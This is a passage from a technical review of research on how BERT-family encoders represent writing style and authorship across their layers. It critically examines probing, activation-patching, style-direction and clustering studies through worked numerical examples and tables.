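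Four of the five researchers published a follow-up study that uses this difference to predict where each encoder gathers information about authorship. They argue that uniform gradients favour gathering it in earlier layers, since every token contributes equally to the average, and that selective gradients let the encoder gather it later. This claim about depth is a hypothesis that needs an experiment, because the algebra describes only how the gradient is divided among tokens at the last layer. Below that layer, attention passes gradients from matched tokens to the unmatched tokens they attended to, so "the" can still receive a gradient indirectly.

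Another, more practical problem with the comparison is that both copies used a temperature of 0.5. Kulumba and colleagues chose this value because token comparison produces large scores on long passages, and they note that search models typically use 0.05 to 0.1. A mean-pooling score is always between −1 and 1, so at 0.5 the loss can't sharply separate good rankings from poor ones. If the same-author passage scored 1 and all 256 others scored 0, the ranking would be perfect, but the loss would still be 3.57, compared with 5.55 for an encoder that gave every passage the same score. At 0.05, the loss for the perfect ranking would be almost 0.

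The temperature also affects which mistakes training concentrates on. The gradient for each wrong passage is proportional to $e^{s(a,n)/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, a very similar passage scoring 0.9 counts only six times as much as an unrelated one scoring 0, so many easy passages can outweigh the few difficult ones. Token comparison doesn't have this limitation because it adds up more than a hundred similarities for a typical four-sentence passage.

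The mean-pooling copy seems to have trained badly. E5, a search model with no authorship training, reached a recall at 20 of 0.167 on the four-sentence passages with its own mean pooling, against 0.121 for the mean-pooling copy, though the copy was slightly ahead at 100 results. On fan fiction, which none of the models had trained on, the mean-pooling copy chose the right author between two candidates 52.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. E5 scored 62.8% and token comparison 71.9%. Much of the fourfold gap may therefore come from the temperature, and retraining the mean-pooling copy at 0.05 would show how much.

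### Surface features are equally readable in every encoder

One explanation for the gap is that an encoder learns more about style when trained with token comparison. The follow-up study tested this by training linear probes at every layer to predict surface style features, including word length, capitalisation, punctuation and the frequency of particular function words. It compared the encoders trained with mean pooling, token comparison and two-token patches, and used E5 as a control. The table gives each feature's highest $R^2$ at any layer.

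| Feature | Mean pooling | Token comparison | Two-token patches | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
| Frequency of "we" | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.493 |
| Frequency of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Full stops | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
| Colons | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.463 |

The scores hardly differ, and the three trained encoders also matched layer by layer. Authorship training evidently didn't create these features, since E5 has them too. The follow-up study concludes that the gap comes from how each score uses the encoder's information, not from what the encoder has learned.

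For countable features, the probes support the claim that the scoring method doesn't affect what is readable. They are weaker evidence about style in general, because no feature in the table measures how a writer builds sentences or moves from one point to the next in an argument. The table also has no probe that predicts the author, which is the property the encoders differ on.

The probes also take averaged token vectors as input, so they lose the same information as mean pooling. Suppose one encoder gives a two-token text the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another gives it (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both averages are (1, 1), so a probe can't distinguish the encoders, although token comparison could produce very different results for them. If training with token comparison leads an encoder to put stylistic information in particular tokens, these probes could miss it.

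The near-identical scores are a little suspicious. E5 starts from a different model, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), yet its score for "the" matches the others to three decimal places. Mean-pooled input embeddings already reflect how often "the" occurs, so a probe should predict this frequency easily from any encoder. A shared score of only 0.496 suggests that something other than the encoder, perhaps the short texts or the probe itself, limits the score. In that case, real differences between encoders could fail to show up in the results.

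### Evidence that the encoders did learn different things

Most of the advantage of token comparison appears only when the encoder is trained with it from the start. Kulumba and colleagues took an encoder trained with mean pooling and scored its hidden states by token comparison. On four-sentence passages, recall at 20 rose from 0.121 to 0.147, about 7% of the way to the 0.485 reached by the encoder trained with token comparison. The same change raised E5's recall from 0.167 to 0.203. If the encoders differed only in how their information is read, changing the scoring method after training should have closed most of the gap.

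That result alone could mean that the mean-pooling encoder holds the information in a form that suits neither score. Another result in *HALvest-Contrastive* points more directly to training. One version of the model learned where to divide a text into patches. During training, it learned to start a new patch with a probability of about one third at each token, which gives patches of about three tokens. At test time, it started a new patch only where the probability exceeded one half, and no token passed that threshold, so each text became a single patch.

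A single patch is the average of the whole text, so comparing two of them is the same operation as mean pooling. Yet the table of results gives this version a recall at 20 of 0.452 on four-sentence passages:

| How the encoder trained | How it scored texts at test time | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | One average per text | 0.121 |
| Mean pooling | Token comparison | 0.147 |
| Learned patches | One average per text, if the patches collapsed as described | 0.452 |
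| Token comparison | Token comparison | 0.485 |

Kulumba and colleagues write that the results for this version "track mean pooling", but its score of 0.452 is nearly four times mean pooling's 0.121, and the difference is similar for other passage lengths. The model may still have been using several patches when it produced these scores. If it wasn't, one average per text can reach 93% of the recall of token comparison when the encoder is trained differently. That would contradict the follow-up study's conclusion, because the main obstacle would be how mean pooling affects the encoder's training rather than what information mean pooling can extract.

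Counting the patches at test time would show which of these explanations is right. The probe results show that some surface features are equally available in all the encoders, but they don't explain the fourfold gap.

### Restoring one layer at a time

The follow-up study also used activation patching to find which layers affect the score. The experimenter first does a clean run, in which the encoder reads the original texts, and a corrupted run, in which some change disrupts the information. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run but replaces hidden states at one layer with those from the clean run. If this restores the original result, the replaced states carried the information needed to produce it. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how the effect varies with depth.

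The follow-up study applied this to 148 sets of three texts. After each replacement, it measured rank recovery, the share of sets in which the same-author text once again scored higher than the text by someone else. Guessing would give a rank recovery of 0.5. The study defines the consolidation point as the earliest layer where rank recovery exceeds 0.75, which is halfway between guessing and perfect recovery.

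With mean pooling, rank recovery passed 0.5 at about layer 9 of 22, passed 0.75 at layer 10 and was nearly perfect by layer 13. With token comparison, it stayed below 0.5 until about layer 15, passed 0.75 at layer 16 and reached at least 0.90 by layer 20. Two-token patches consolidated at layer 15. The threshold of 0.75 is arbitrary, but the curves rise so steeply that a nearby threshold would give a similar gap.

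The gap of about six layers appeared in all three groups of texts. One group had only 28 to 33 sets that the encoders initially ranked correctly. With 30 sets, a rank recovery of 0.75 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and with all 148 it is still nearly 4. The data can therefore support a difference of several layers but not the difference between layers 15 and 16, a limit acknowledged in the study.

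The researchers also measured how much each replacement changed the score, whether or not it changed the ranking. Token-comparison scores changed most, and mean-pooling scores changed about a tenth as much. The researchers take this as a sign that averaging compresses the information. But a mean-pooling score lies between −1 and 1, while a token-comparison score is a sum that can exceed 100 for a four-sentence passage. Unless the researchers put both on a common scale, a large difference would be expected from the formulas alone.

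### How the depth changes during training

The researchers repeated the patching on saved copies of each encoder from eight points in training, starting before the first step. They used one of the three groups of texts and a finer measure, the percentage of the lost score that a replacement restores. This measure can take extreme values when the clean and corrupted scores are close, so the general shape of the curves is more reliable than their height.

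With mean pooling, recovery was concentrated in the encoder's highest layers at step 500 and then spread downwards. The curve's steep rise was at layer 15 by step 3,000, layer 13 by step 10,000 and layer 9 at the end.

For token comparison, recovery was high at layers 5 to 10 at step 1,500. By step 5,000 this early peak had disappeared, and recovery was concentrated from layer 19 upwards. The researchers suggest that the encoder first relied on exact word matches, which are easy to find in lower layers, and moved to deeper layers as those matches stopped being enough. This is plausible because other experiments also found word identity easiest to read in early layers. Removing the words that the two texts share and repeating the patching at step 1,500 would test the explanation directly. The encoder with two-token patches showed no early peak, and its recovery grew gradually in the upper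 layers before a smaller rise appeared at layers 10 to 15.

These changes make it harder to attribute the consolidation point to the scoring method. In a mean-pooling encoder at step 3,000, the steep rise comes at layer 15, about where it comes in the fully trained token-comparison encoder. If the depth shifts this much during training, part of the final six-layer gap could reflect how far each encoder had progressed when training stopped. It would be fairer to compare encoders that recognise authors equally well.

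### What the patching replaced

The low recovery in early layers presents a more basic difficulty. In ModernBERT, as in BERT, the hidden states at one layer determine all the hidden states above it. If $H^{(\ell)}$ stands for all the hidden states of a text at layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell+1}$ to $F_{22}$ for the remaining layers, then

$$H^{(22)} = F_{22}\big(\cdots F_{\ell+1}(H^{(\ell)})\cdots\big)$$

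Replacing every hidden state at layer $\ell$ with its clean version therefore reproduces the clean output exactly, so recovery should be perfect at any layer, whether 3 or 20. Restoring all the hidden states of only one of the three texts might give lower recovery, but it would also be the same at every layer. Recovery that rises with depth must come from replacing only some of a text's hidden states, or from a different procedure.

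The meaning of the curve depends on which part was replaced. If the patch replaced the states of half the tokens at layer 3, the clean tokens would pass through 19 more layers of attention, each mixing in information from corrupted neighbours. At layer 20, only two would remain. Recovery would therefore tend to rise with depth even if information about the author were spread evenly through the encoder. The six-layer gap could then arise because token comparison is more easily disturbed by corrupted neighbours, rather than because its encoder gathers authorship information later.

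A partial replacement could also explain why rank recovery for token comparison fell below chance, to 0.3–0.4, between layers 3 and 12. Adding correct information should not normally make a ranking worse, but a mixture of clean and corrupted states is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so its effect on the score is hard to predict.

It is also unclear which encoder the researchers patched. The follow-up study labels its mean-pooling model "layerwise", but *HALvest-Contrastive* treats layerwise pooling as a separate variant and leaves it out of the final tests. If the researchers patched that variant, the consolidation point at layer 10 and the recall of 0.121 come from different models.

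The Hugging Face page for *deep-stylometry-modernbert-mean*, the public copy of the mean-pooling encoder, has instructions for loading the model and scoring texts, and a link to the group's code. It doesn't include which hidden states the patching replaced, so the consolidation points at layers 10, 15 and 16 are provisional.

Other researchers can check most of them. Kulumba has released the mean-pooling, layerwise and token-comparison encoders in *Deep-Stylometry*, along with one that uses whole words as patches. Researchers could first replace every hidden state to confirm that recovery is perfect at all 22 layers. They could then replace chosen tokens, or only what a single layer adds, and compare the curves. They would also need to run the same tests on a pretrained encoder without authorship training before applying any of these depths to BERT as Google released it.

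## Does the answer depend on which kind of style is measured?

In the experiments behind the four views, "style" means different things. Krauss and colleagues compared text types, and Banerjee and colleagues compared imitations of ten authors. The patching study described above, *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026), probed for countable features such as word length. If these kinds of style are easiest to read at different depths, more than one of the views could be true.

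One way to check is to measure several kinds of style in the same models with the same method. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) did this in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* for three features of word choice: complexity ("assist" instead of "help"), formality ("father" instead of "dad") and figurativeness ("plummet" instead of "fall").

### Turning seven pairs into a direction

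For each feature, Lyu and colleagues chose seven pairs of expressions with roughly the same meaning. In each pair, $b_k$ has more of the feature than $a_k$. They subtracted the vector of $a_k$ from that of $b_k$, which should remove most of the shared meaning, and averaged the seven differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\big(h(b_k) - h(a_k)\big)$$

The result is a direction in the vector space. They scored a new text by averaging the cosine similarities between its word vectors and this direction.

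Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "help" at (2, 1) and "assist" at (3, 3). The difference is (1, 2). If the other six pairs gave the same difference, (1, 2) would be the direction for complexity. For a new pair, "toys" at (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that direction, and "playthings" at (2, 3) has 0.99. The method would therefore correctly pick "playthings" as the more complex word.

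In every test item, the method had to choose between two texts with similar meanings, so guessing would be right about half the time. In one figurativeness item, for example, it had to prefer "You must adhere to the rules" to "You must obey the rules".

The method trains no probe, so a high score can't come from a probe that learned the task on its own. But seven pairs can share more than the intended feature. For example, the complex expressions also tend to be longer and rarer than the simple ones. One formality pair also has "jesus" as the formal version of "my gosh".

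Lyu and colleagues tested every layer of seven encoders, chose the best layer on one set of examples and measured accuracy on another. They also tested two baselines. One treats rarer words as more complex, formal and figurative. The other builds new directions from the same pairs using static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the encoders, with the best layer in brackets, and for GloVe, the better of the two static embeddings.

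| Feature | Word frequency | GloVe | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0 | 76.8 | 68.7 (1) | 68.1 (1) | 64.3 (1) |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4 | 82.8 | 63.2 (7) | 67.7 (3) | 82.4 (12) |
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 (10) | 82.3 (14) | 86.2 (4) |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 (6) | 73.0 (5) | 75.3 (4) |
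| Figurativeness, sentences | 49.7 | 54.3 | 66.5 (10) | 72.9 (14) | 63.9 (4) |

### Where each feature was clearest

The formality of words and phrases gave the most consistent result. In all seven encoders, the best layer was 0 or 1, even when the researchers scored each phrase by its most formal word instead of averaging. This makes sense because "father" is more formal than "dad" in almost any context. GloVe's vectors, which are the same in every context, also did better on this test than any encoder.

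Figurativeness usually depends on context. "Adhere" is literal when tape adheres to a wall and figurative when people adhere to rules. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context, so it should do badly, and it scored only 54.3%. The best score was 72.9%, at layer 14 of 24 in BERT-large. But the best layer was 10 of 12 in BERT-base and 4 of 24 in RoBERTa-large. The test had only 243 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the exact best layer in each model is uncertain.

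Lyu and colleagues report that information about complexity is clearer and more consistent after layer 4. They base this on curves in which each point averages all the layers up to that depth. Layer 12 makes up only one-thirteenth of the final average, so the curve would flatten in the upper layers even if those layers differed a good deal from one another. When they plotted each layer separately, they found the curves "noticeably more chaotic", with no clear general trend.

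The complexity result is also in doubt because the word-frequency baseline scored 83.2% on words and phrases, slightly better than either BERT model. The direction for complexity may therefore have captured little more than how rare a word is. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that word frequency peaks early, yet the best layers here are 10 and 14. This may be because Lyu and colleagues tested words and phrases without a surrounding sentence, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found that words on their own give later peaks than words in context.

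Scores on sentence formality varied most between models, from 56.4% for the base version of XLM-RoBERTa to 82.4% for RoBERTa-large. The BERT models converted all text to lower case, which removes a useful sign of formality in sentences that people posted online. Lowercasing can't fully explain the low scores, because XLM-RoBERTa keeps capital letters. The frequency baseline scored below chance, perhaps because slang and strings like "!!" are both rare and informal.

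The best layer therefore depends on the length of the text as well as the kind of style. In BERT-base, formality is easiest to detect at layer 1 in isolated expressions but at layer 7 in sentences, even though both tests used the same seven pairs and the same method to build the formality direction.

### Correcting for crowded vectors

Cosine similarity is unreliable when vectors are anisotropic. Suppose every vector in a layer consists of a large shared part and a small individual part. Subtracting vectors to get the style direction removes the shared part from that direction, but a new word's vector still contains it. If the shared part contributes 10 units along the direction and the individual parts of a simple and a complex word contribute 0.5 and 1, the complex word should score higher. But if the two vectors have lengths of 20 and 22, the cosines are 10.5/20 = 0.525 and 11/22 = 0.500,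 so the simple word scores higher.

Lyu and colleagues tried three corrections:

- All-but-the-top subtracts the average vector and removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most.
- Standardisation subtracts the average and divides each dimension by its standard deviation.
- The rank method replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks, so that a few very large dimensions can't dominate.

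The table gives the accuracy of the best encoder and layer for each correction, in per cent.

| Feature | Uncorrected | All-but-the-top | Standardisation | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, words and phrases | 68.7 | 76.6 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Formality, sentences | 82.4 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| Complexity, words and phrases | 86.2 | 80.3 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| Complexity, sentences | 76.5 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
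| Figurativeness, sentences | 72.9 | 70.9 | 68.3 | 71.8 |

Standardisation raised accuracy on the complexity of words and phrases from 86.2% to 90.4%, compared with 84.8% for GloVe. So at least part of the encoders' weakness on short texts came from the way style was measured. None of the corrections improved the best score on sentences. Lyu and colleagues estimated the averages and standard deviations from only the 14 expressions in the seven pairs, and these estimates may suit other isolated expressions better than words inside sentences.

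The small sample is a particular problem for all-but-the-top. After subtracting the average, 14 vectors can vary in at most 13 directions. The method removes about one direction for every 100 dimensions, or about ten in a large model. Some of those ten may contain the difference between simple and complex wording that the experimenters want to keep.

Crowding could also affect which layer looks best. BERT's vectors generally become more crowded with depth, so an uncorrected score puts deeper layers at a disadvantage and may make a feature look shallower than it is. Lyu and colleagues don't report the best layers for the corrected vectors. But crowding alone can't explain why word formality peaks at the bottom, because word complexity peaked at layers 10 and 14 of the two BERT models under the same uncorrected method.

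### Later studies of related features

Two studies from 2026 address similar questions with other features and trained classifiers. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) describes literary style on five scales and tests how well classifiers can detect each one at different layers of a model more than twice as deep as BERT-base. Its score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text with the trait above a random text without it. The score was almost perfect within layers 0 to 5 for classicism and narrativity, but rose gradually for analyticity, emotionality and ornateness, peaking at layers 15 to 25.

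This supports the idea that depth depends on the kind of style. Archaic function words such as "thou" could reveal classicism at layer 0, whereas recognising a reasoned argument takes more than one word. The paper calls the early pair "surface-level" and the late group "semantic-level", but it applies these labels after the result is known. Narrativity sounds no more superficial than ornateness, and without the layer scores a reader might well have called ornateness surface-level and narrativity semantic-level.

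Figurative language also seems to be detectable much earlier than layer 14. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) trained a small neural network at each layer to predict how concrete a noun is in its sentence, then compared literal and figurative uses of concrete nouns. In every model tested, the average predictions for the two groups had diverged by layer 2 and stayed apart through the final layer.

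This doesn't contradict the result for BERT-large, because a feature can appear at layer 2 and still be clearest at layer 14. A gap between two averages at layer 2 shows that some information is present, while the 72.9% comes from the layer where one method sorted individual sentences best. The two studies also used different probes, and a trained network can pick up information that a direction computed from seven pairs misses.

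Tikhomirova and Wulff's results are another reason to be careful with best layers. They found that RoBERTa-large encodes 58 word properties at a similar level across a broad range of layers, while some other models have sharp peaks in the middle. A best layer of 4 or 12 in RoBERTa-large may therefore score only slightly higher than many other layers.

### Topic and style in whole-text embeddings

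Icard and colleagues varied topic and style separately, using Queneau's bus stories and Fénéon's news items, but their experiment can't show which layers encode either one because each of the 12 embedding models gives one vector per text. Most of the models are products or open models built for search and text comparison.

The researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Because UMAP involves chance, they repeated this 30 times. For a set $X$ of $N$ texts, the dispersion (the average distance from the centre) is

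$$\bar{d}_X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\big\lVert v_i^{(j)} - c_X^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

where $v_i^{(j)}$ is the position of text $i$ in run $j$ and $c_X^{(j)}$ is the average position of the set in that run. If changing the topics spreads texts further than changing the styles, topic has the larger effect.

Topic had the larger effect in most cases, but the exceptions matter for BERT. Ten of the models were trained further to produce useful embeddings of whole texts, which rewards attention to meaning. Topic had the larger effect in 19 of their 20 tests (ten models in two languages). The other two models, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, had only general pretraining, and topic had the larger effect in just one of their four tests, for DistilBERT in English. Even in that test, when all the texts had the same style, DistilBERT placed the varied news items closer together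 than the retellings of one bus journey.

So the experiment is good evidence that topic dominates in models built to compare meaning, and weak evidence about BERT as Google released it.

Icard and colleagues then looked for features that might explain the spread. When they compared the bus story told in many styles with the same story told in one, they found correlations with measures of lexical complexity and readability (0.36 in French, 0.18 in English), function words (−0.28 and −0.25) and punctuation (−0.12 and −0.10). These correlations are modest, and the largest, 0.36, accounts for about 13% of the variation.

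The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. In a related comparison of 146 texts, a correlation of only 0.05 counts as significant at the 1% level, which would take more than 2,600 independent observations. The researchers seem to have compared each of the 73 texts in one set with each of the 73 in the other, giving 5,329 pairs that aren't independent. Pairing the texts this way also changes what the correlation measures. The average difference between the two sets cancels out over all the pairs, so the correlation shows whether texts far from the centre of their own set tend to have more or less of the feature, not whether the feature explains why one set is more spread out.

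### Real French authors and their imitations

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used recognisable authors instead of Queneau's exercises. It uses 96 versions of another bus story, by Stéphane Tufféry, and 96 extracts each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rewrote all 96 versions in the style of each novelist, which added 864 imitations. The researchers embedded every text with 13 models, including DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, again using one vector per text.

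They also checked whether the imitations were recognisable, which Banerjee and colleagues don't report doing for their openings. A classifier trained on short sequences of letters from the real novels identified the right author for 96.6% of unseen extracts and 66.4% of the imitations; guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4o's imitations were the hardest to recognise, at 55.9%. A second classifier, which used only function words, identified 26% of GPT-4o's imitations of Proust. If the GPT-4 openings were similar, their styles did differ, but probably much less than those of the ten authors.

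The embeddings were only weakly related to style. The strongest correlation between dispersion and any feature was 0.21, which accounts for under 5% of the variation. This was for named entities (people, places and organisations) in the comparison with Yourcenar. Named entities also gave the strongest result for Proust. The researchers count them as part of an author's style because *Mémoires d'Hadrien* is full of historical references, but they are at least as much a part of the book's content.

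The correlations mostly weakened for the imitations, which all tell the bus story. The correlation for named entities fell from 0.20 to 0.18 for Proust and from 0.21 to 0.12 for Yourcenar, but rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for Céline. The correlations combine all 13 models, so they don't show whether DistilBERT behaves like the rest.

The choice of two dimensions is also questionable. The researchers chose two because that best preserved each model's purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common group in their cluster. If the three groups are bus stories, novels and imitations, purity can't be lower than 69%, because imitations make up 69% of the texts. But 12 of the 13 models have lower scores, so the researchers must have calculated purity in some other way.

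### The results by kind of style

The table puts these results beside the earlier ones. "Depth" means the layer where the feature was clearest, unless the entry gives a range.

| Kind of style | Study | Model | Measure | Depth reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Kulumba and colleagues | ModernBERT trained on authors; E5 | Linear probes | Readable at every layer |
| Formality of words | Lyu and colleagues | BERT-base | Similarity to a style direction | Layer 1 of 12 |
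| Formality of sentences | Lyu and colleagues | BERT-base; RoBERTa-large | Similarity to a style direction | Layer 7 of 12; layer 12 of 24 |
| Complexity of sentences | Lyu and colleagues | BERT-base | Similarity to a style direction | Layer 6 of 12 |
| Figurativeness | Lyu and colleagues | BERT-large | Similarity to a style direction | Layer 14 of 24 |
| Figurative nouns | *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* | Several language models | Predicted concreteness | Distinct from layer 2 to the last |
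| Classicism, narrativity | *LITERARYBIGFIVE* | A deeper language model | AUC | Layers 0 to 5 |
| Analyticity, emotionality, ornateness | *LITERARYBIGFIVE* | A deeper language model | AUC | Layers 15 to 25 |
| Text type | Krauss and colleagues | BERT-base | GDV of [CLS] vectors | Layer 1 of 12, weakly |
| Authorial style, imitated | Banerjee and colleagues | BERT-base | GDV of [CLS] vectors | No layer |
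| Authorial style, real writers | Alshomary and colleagues | Small RoBERTa trained on authors | Finding texts by the same author | Early layers help on new kinds of text, late ones on familiar kinds |
| Many styles of one story | Icard and colleagues | 12 embedding models | Dispersion | Not measured by layer |
| Three French novelists | *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* | 13 embedding models | Dispersion | Not measured by layer |

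Separating the kinds of style removes much of the conflict between the results for the fables and the openings. A children's story and a mystery differ in their choice of words, and the formality of words is easiest to detect at layers 0 and 1. The text types of the fables separate best at layer 1, so the early "style" there may consist largely of word-choice features such as formality. The matching layers are only suggestive evidence, because Krauss and colleagues read the [CLS] vector while Lyu and colleagues read the vectors of the words themselves. A study that finds no early layer for authors who differ in subtler ways does not contradict the fable result.

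Style can also come first and still be readable at every layer. Word formality can be clearest at layer 1 while probes still detect punctuation and word length at layer 20. These claims conflict only if "first" means that the information disappears in later layers, and none of these studies shows that for style as a whole.

The evidence on authorial style is still mixed. Banerjee and colleagues found no layer in BERT where texts group by author, but encoders trained on real writers recognise authors well and use several layers to do it. Both results concern the same kind of style, but the studies differ in whether the encoder was trained to recognise authors, whether the texts were genuine, and whether the measure required texts by the same author to group together.

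The effect of content is also unsettled. Narrative groups dominated in BERT-base when every version retold the same few lines, but the bus stories gave mixed results in the two models without special training. Both experiments compared topic with style, so their results may differ because of how strongly each experiment varied topic and style.

Some differences in depth come from how a feature is scored, not from how style is defined. When Lyu and colleagues scored sentence complexity in BERT-large by averaging over the words, the best layer was 5. When they scored the same sentences using only the most complex word in each, the best layer was 24, the last one.

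## Does a feature have to form clusters to count as encoded?

A clustering score and a linear probe can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same vectors encode a feature. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) used both on the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. ChatGPT labelled 5,088 words and short phrases as character, time, space, causality or "others", and the researchers checked every label by hand. They then took each item's vector from the last layer of BERT-base.

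A linear probe labelled unseen items with 94% accuracy using BERT's vectors and 47% using random vectors with the same variance. The researchers also grouped BERT's vectors with K-means, which uses only distances, and compared the groups with the labels. The adjusted Rand index was 0.081, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. Bei and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes these narrative categories, but not as separate clusters.

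Always guessing "others" would have scored 70.1%, well above the 47% for the probe on random vectors. That probe did worse because its training gave extra weight to rare labels. Results for the rare categories are more informative. The BERT probe found 80% of the time items, 66% of the space items and 6 of the 8 causality items. But the BERT probe may have relied on recognising individual words. About 60% of the character items are pronouns, and the 25 causality items in the whole dataset consist of only seven different words. The 47% doesn't measure how well a probe could do from word identity alone, because each occurrence of a word got its own random vector.

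The index of 0.081 is low partly because of how the researchers set up the clustering. They left out "others" and asked for 12 groups, although only four categories remained and 78% of the remaining items were characters. Even perfectly pure groups, with one each for time, space and causality and the characters split evenly among the other nine, would have scored only about 0.11. The real groups weren't pure, since characters dominated 11 of them and none was mainly about space or causality. The study therefore illustrates the disagreement well but is weak evidence about its size, and it covers only one layer.

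### Ten stories in ten styles

The two methods can disagree even when the data contain no noise. The following example uses invented data but copies the design that Banerjee and colleagues used for their openings: ten stories, ten styles, and ten rewrites of each combination.

Suppose each text's position is the sum of a story part and a style part. Any two different story parts are 10 apart, any two different style parts are 1 apart, and the style differences are at right angles to the story differences. Rewrites with the same story and style have the same position. Two texts that differ in both story and style are then $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$ apart, so the style difference adds only about 0.05 to the distance.

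Now group the texts by style. Each text shares its style with 99 others. Nine of them also share its story and are at distance 0, while the other 90 are at distance 10. Of the pairs from two different styles, a tenth share a story and are 1 apart, and the rest are 10.05 apart:

$$\text{within} = \frac{9 \times 0 + 90 \times 10}{99} = 9.09 \qquad \text{between} = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10.05 = 9.14$$

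Grouping the texts by style gives a difference of about −0.05 between the within-group and between-group values. Grouping them by story gives 0.91 within groups and 10.04 between groups, a difference of about −9.14. By this measure, the stories are about 170 times as well separated as the styles, although they are only ten times as far apart.

A linear probe would still identify every style correctly. It can use just the directions in which the styles differ, so the story doesn't affect its answer. It would also work on an eleventh story that wasn't in its training data, provided the styles shifted that story in the same directions.

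The style score also depends on how far apart the stories are. In the table, the styles are always exactly 1 apart, and only the distance between the stories changes. A negative score means texts in the same style are closer together than texts in different styles.

| Distance between stories | Style score with ten rewrites of each combination | Style score with one rewrite of each combination |
|---|---|---|
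| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −0.14 | +0.31 |
| 10 | −0.05 | +0.86 |

When every story appears in every style, the scores for story and style are coupled, and strong separation by content can hide style. This is partly because a small difference adds very little to the total distance when it is at right angles to a large one. The rest comes from the counting effect seen in the fable study, where only texts of different types could share a fable. With one rewrite of each combination of story and style, the counting effect is strong enough to turn the score positive when the stories are far apart.

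In this example, subtracting each story's average vector from all its versions would solve the problem by removing the story part. The style score would then be −1.00 in every row of the table.

For the openings, this means that an author score near zero is weak evidence that BERT doesn't encode authorial style. Suppose the ten rewrites of each combination are about 3 apart, in directions unrelated to story or style. The style score is then +0.01 and the story score is −7.3. If the texts had no differences in style at all, the style score would be +0.07. Banerjee and colleagues found author scores close to zero or slightly positive, and both cases would look like that on their graph. They didn't train a probe to predict the author, so we don't know whether a probe could identify any of the ten styles from their [CLS] vectors.

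The groupings in the fable study by Krauss and colleagues were weak, so the coupling probably had only a small effect. The coupling can't explain why text types were least distinct at layer 7, because the fables were also becoming less distinct by that layer.

### A few large dimensions

In the invented example, most of the distance comes from the story, but in real models it can come from something with little connection to either story or style. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia at every layer of BERT and three other models, and found that between one and five dimensions often dominated the comparison. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the average cosine similarity.

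They then removed the largest dimension and tested how well similarities computed from the other 767 predicted the original similarities. The table shows the share of variance that the remaining dimensions explain in BERT, for cosine similarity and for straight-line distance.

| Layer | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 38.3% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 11.9% | 76.2% |
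| 11 | 4.6% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 21.3% | 99.0% |

Removing one dimension from layer 11 almost completely changes which tokens count as similar under cosine similarity. Straight-line distance is much more reliable in BERT, except in layers 10 and 11. It isn't reliable in every model, because one dimension determined nearly all of the distance in XLNet's last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted words changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, removing the large dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had little effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the similarity and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT, but the share was still a poor measure of the dimension's importance.

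In all the models, these dimensions responded strongly to full stops, the first position in the input, or both. This could affect studies of style that use mean pooling. A text with short sentences has more full stops, so one large dimension could shift its average and make sentence length look like the main difference between authors. A study that compares only [CLS] vectors avoids mixing positions, because [CLS] always comes first.

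The usual correction is standardisation, one of those that Lyu and colleagues tried. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it by comparing the models' similarities for pairs of words with people's ratings. Standardisation improved agreement at every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Similarities from later layers then matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The large dimensions explain much of the decline that earlier researchers had seen in the last layers.

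The GDV includes the same scaling, but it scales each dimension separately, and a feature can be spread over many dimensions. In a vector with two numbers, if the story changes the first number by 10 and the style changes the second by 1, scaling makes the two changes equally large. But if the story adds 7 to both numbers, while the style adds 0.7 to one and subtracts 0.7 from the other, both numbers vary by the same amount. Scaling then shrinks them equally, so the story's effect remains ten times as large as the style's.

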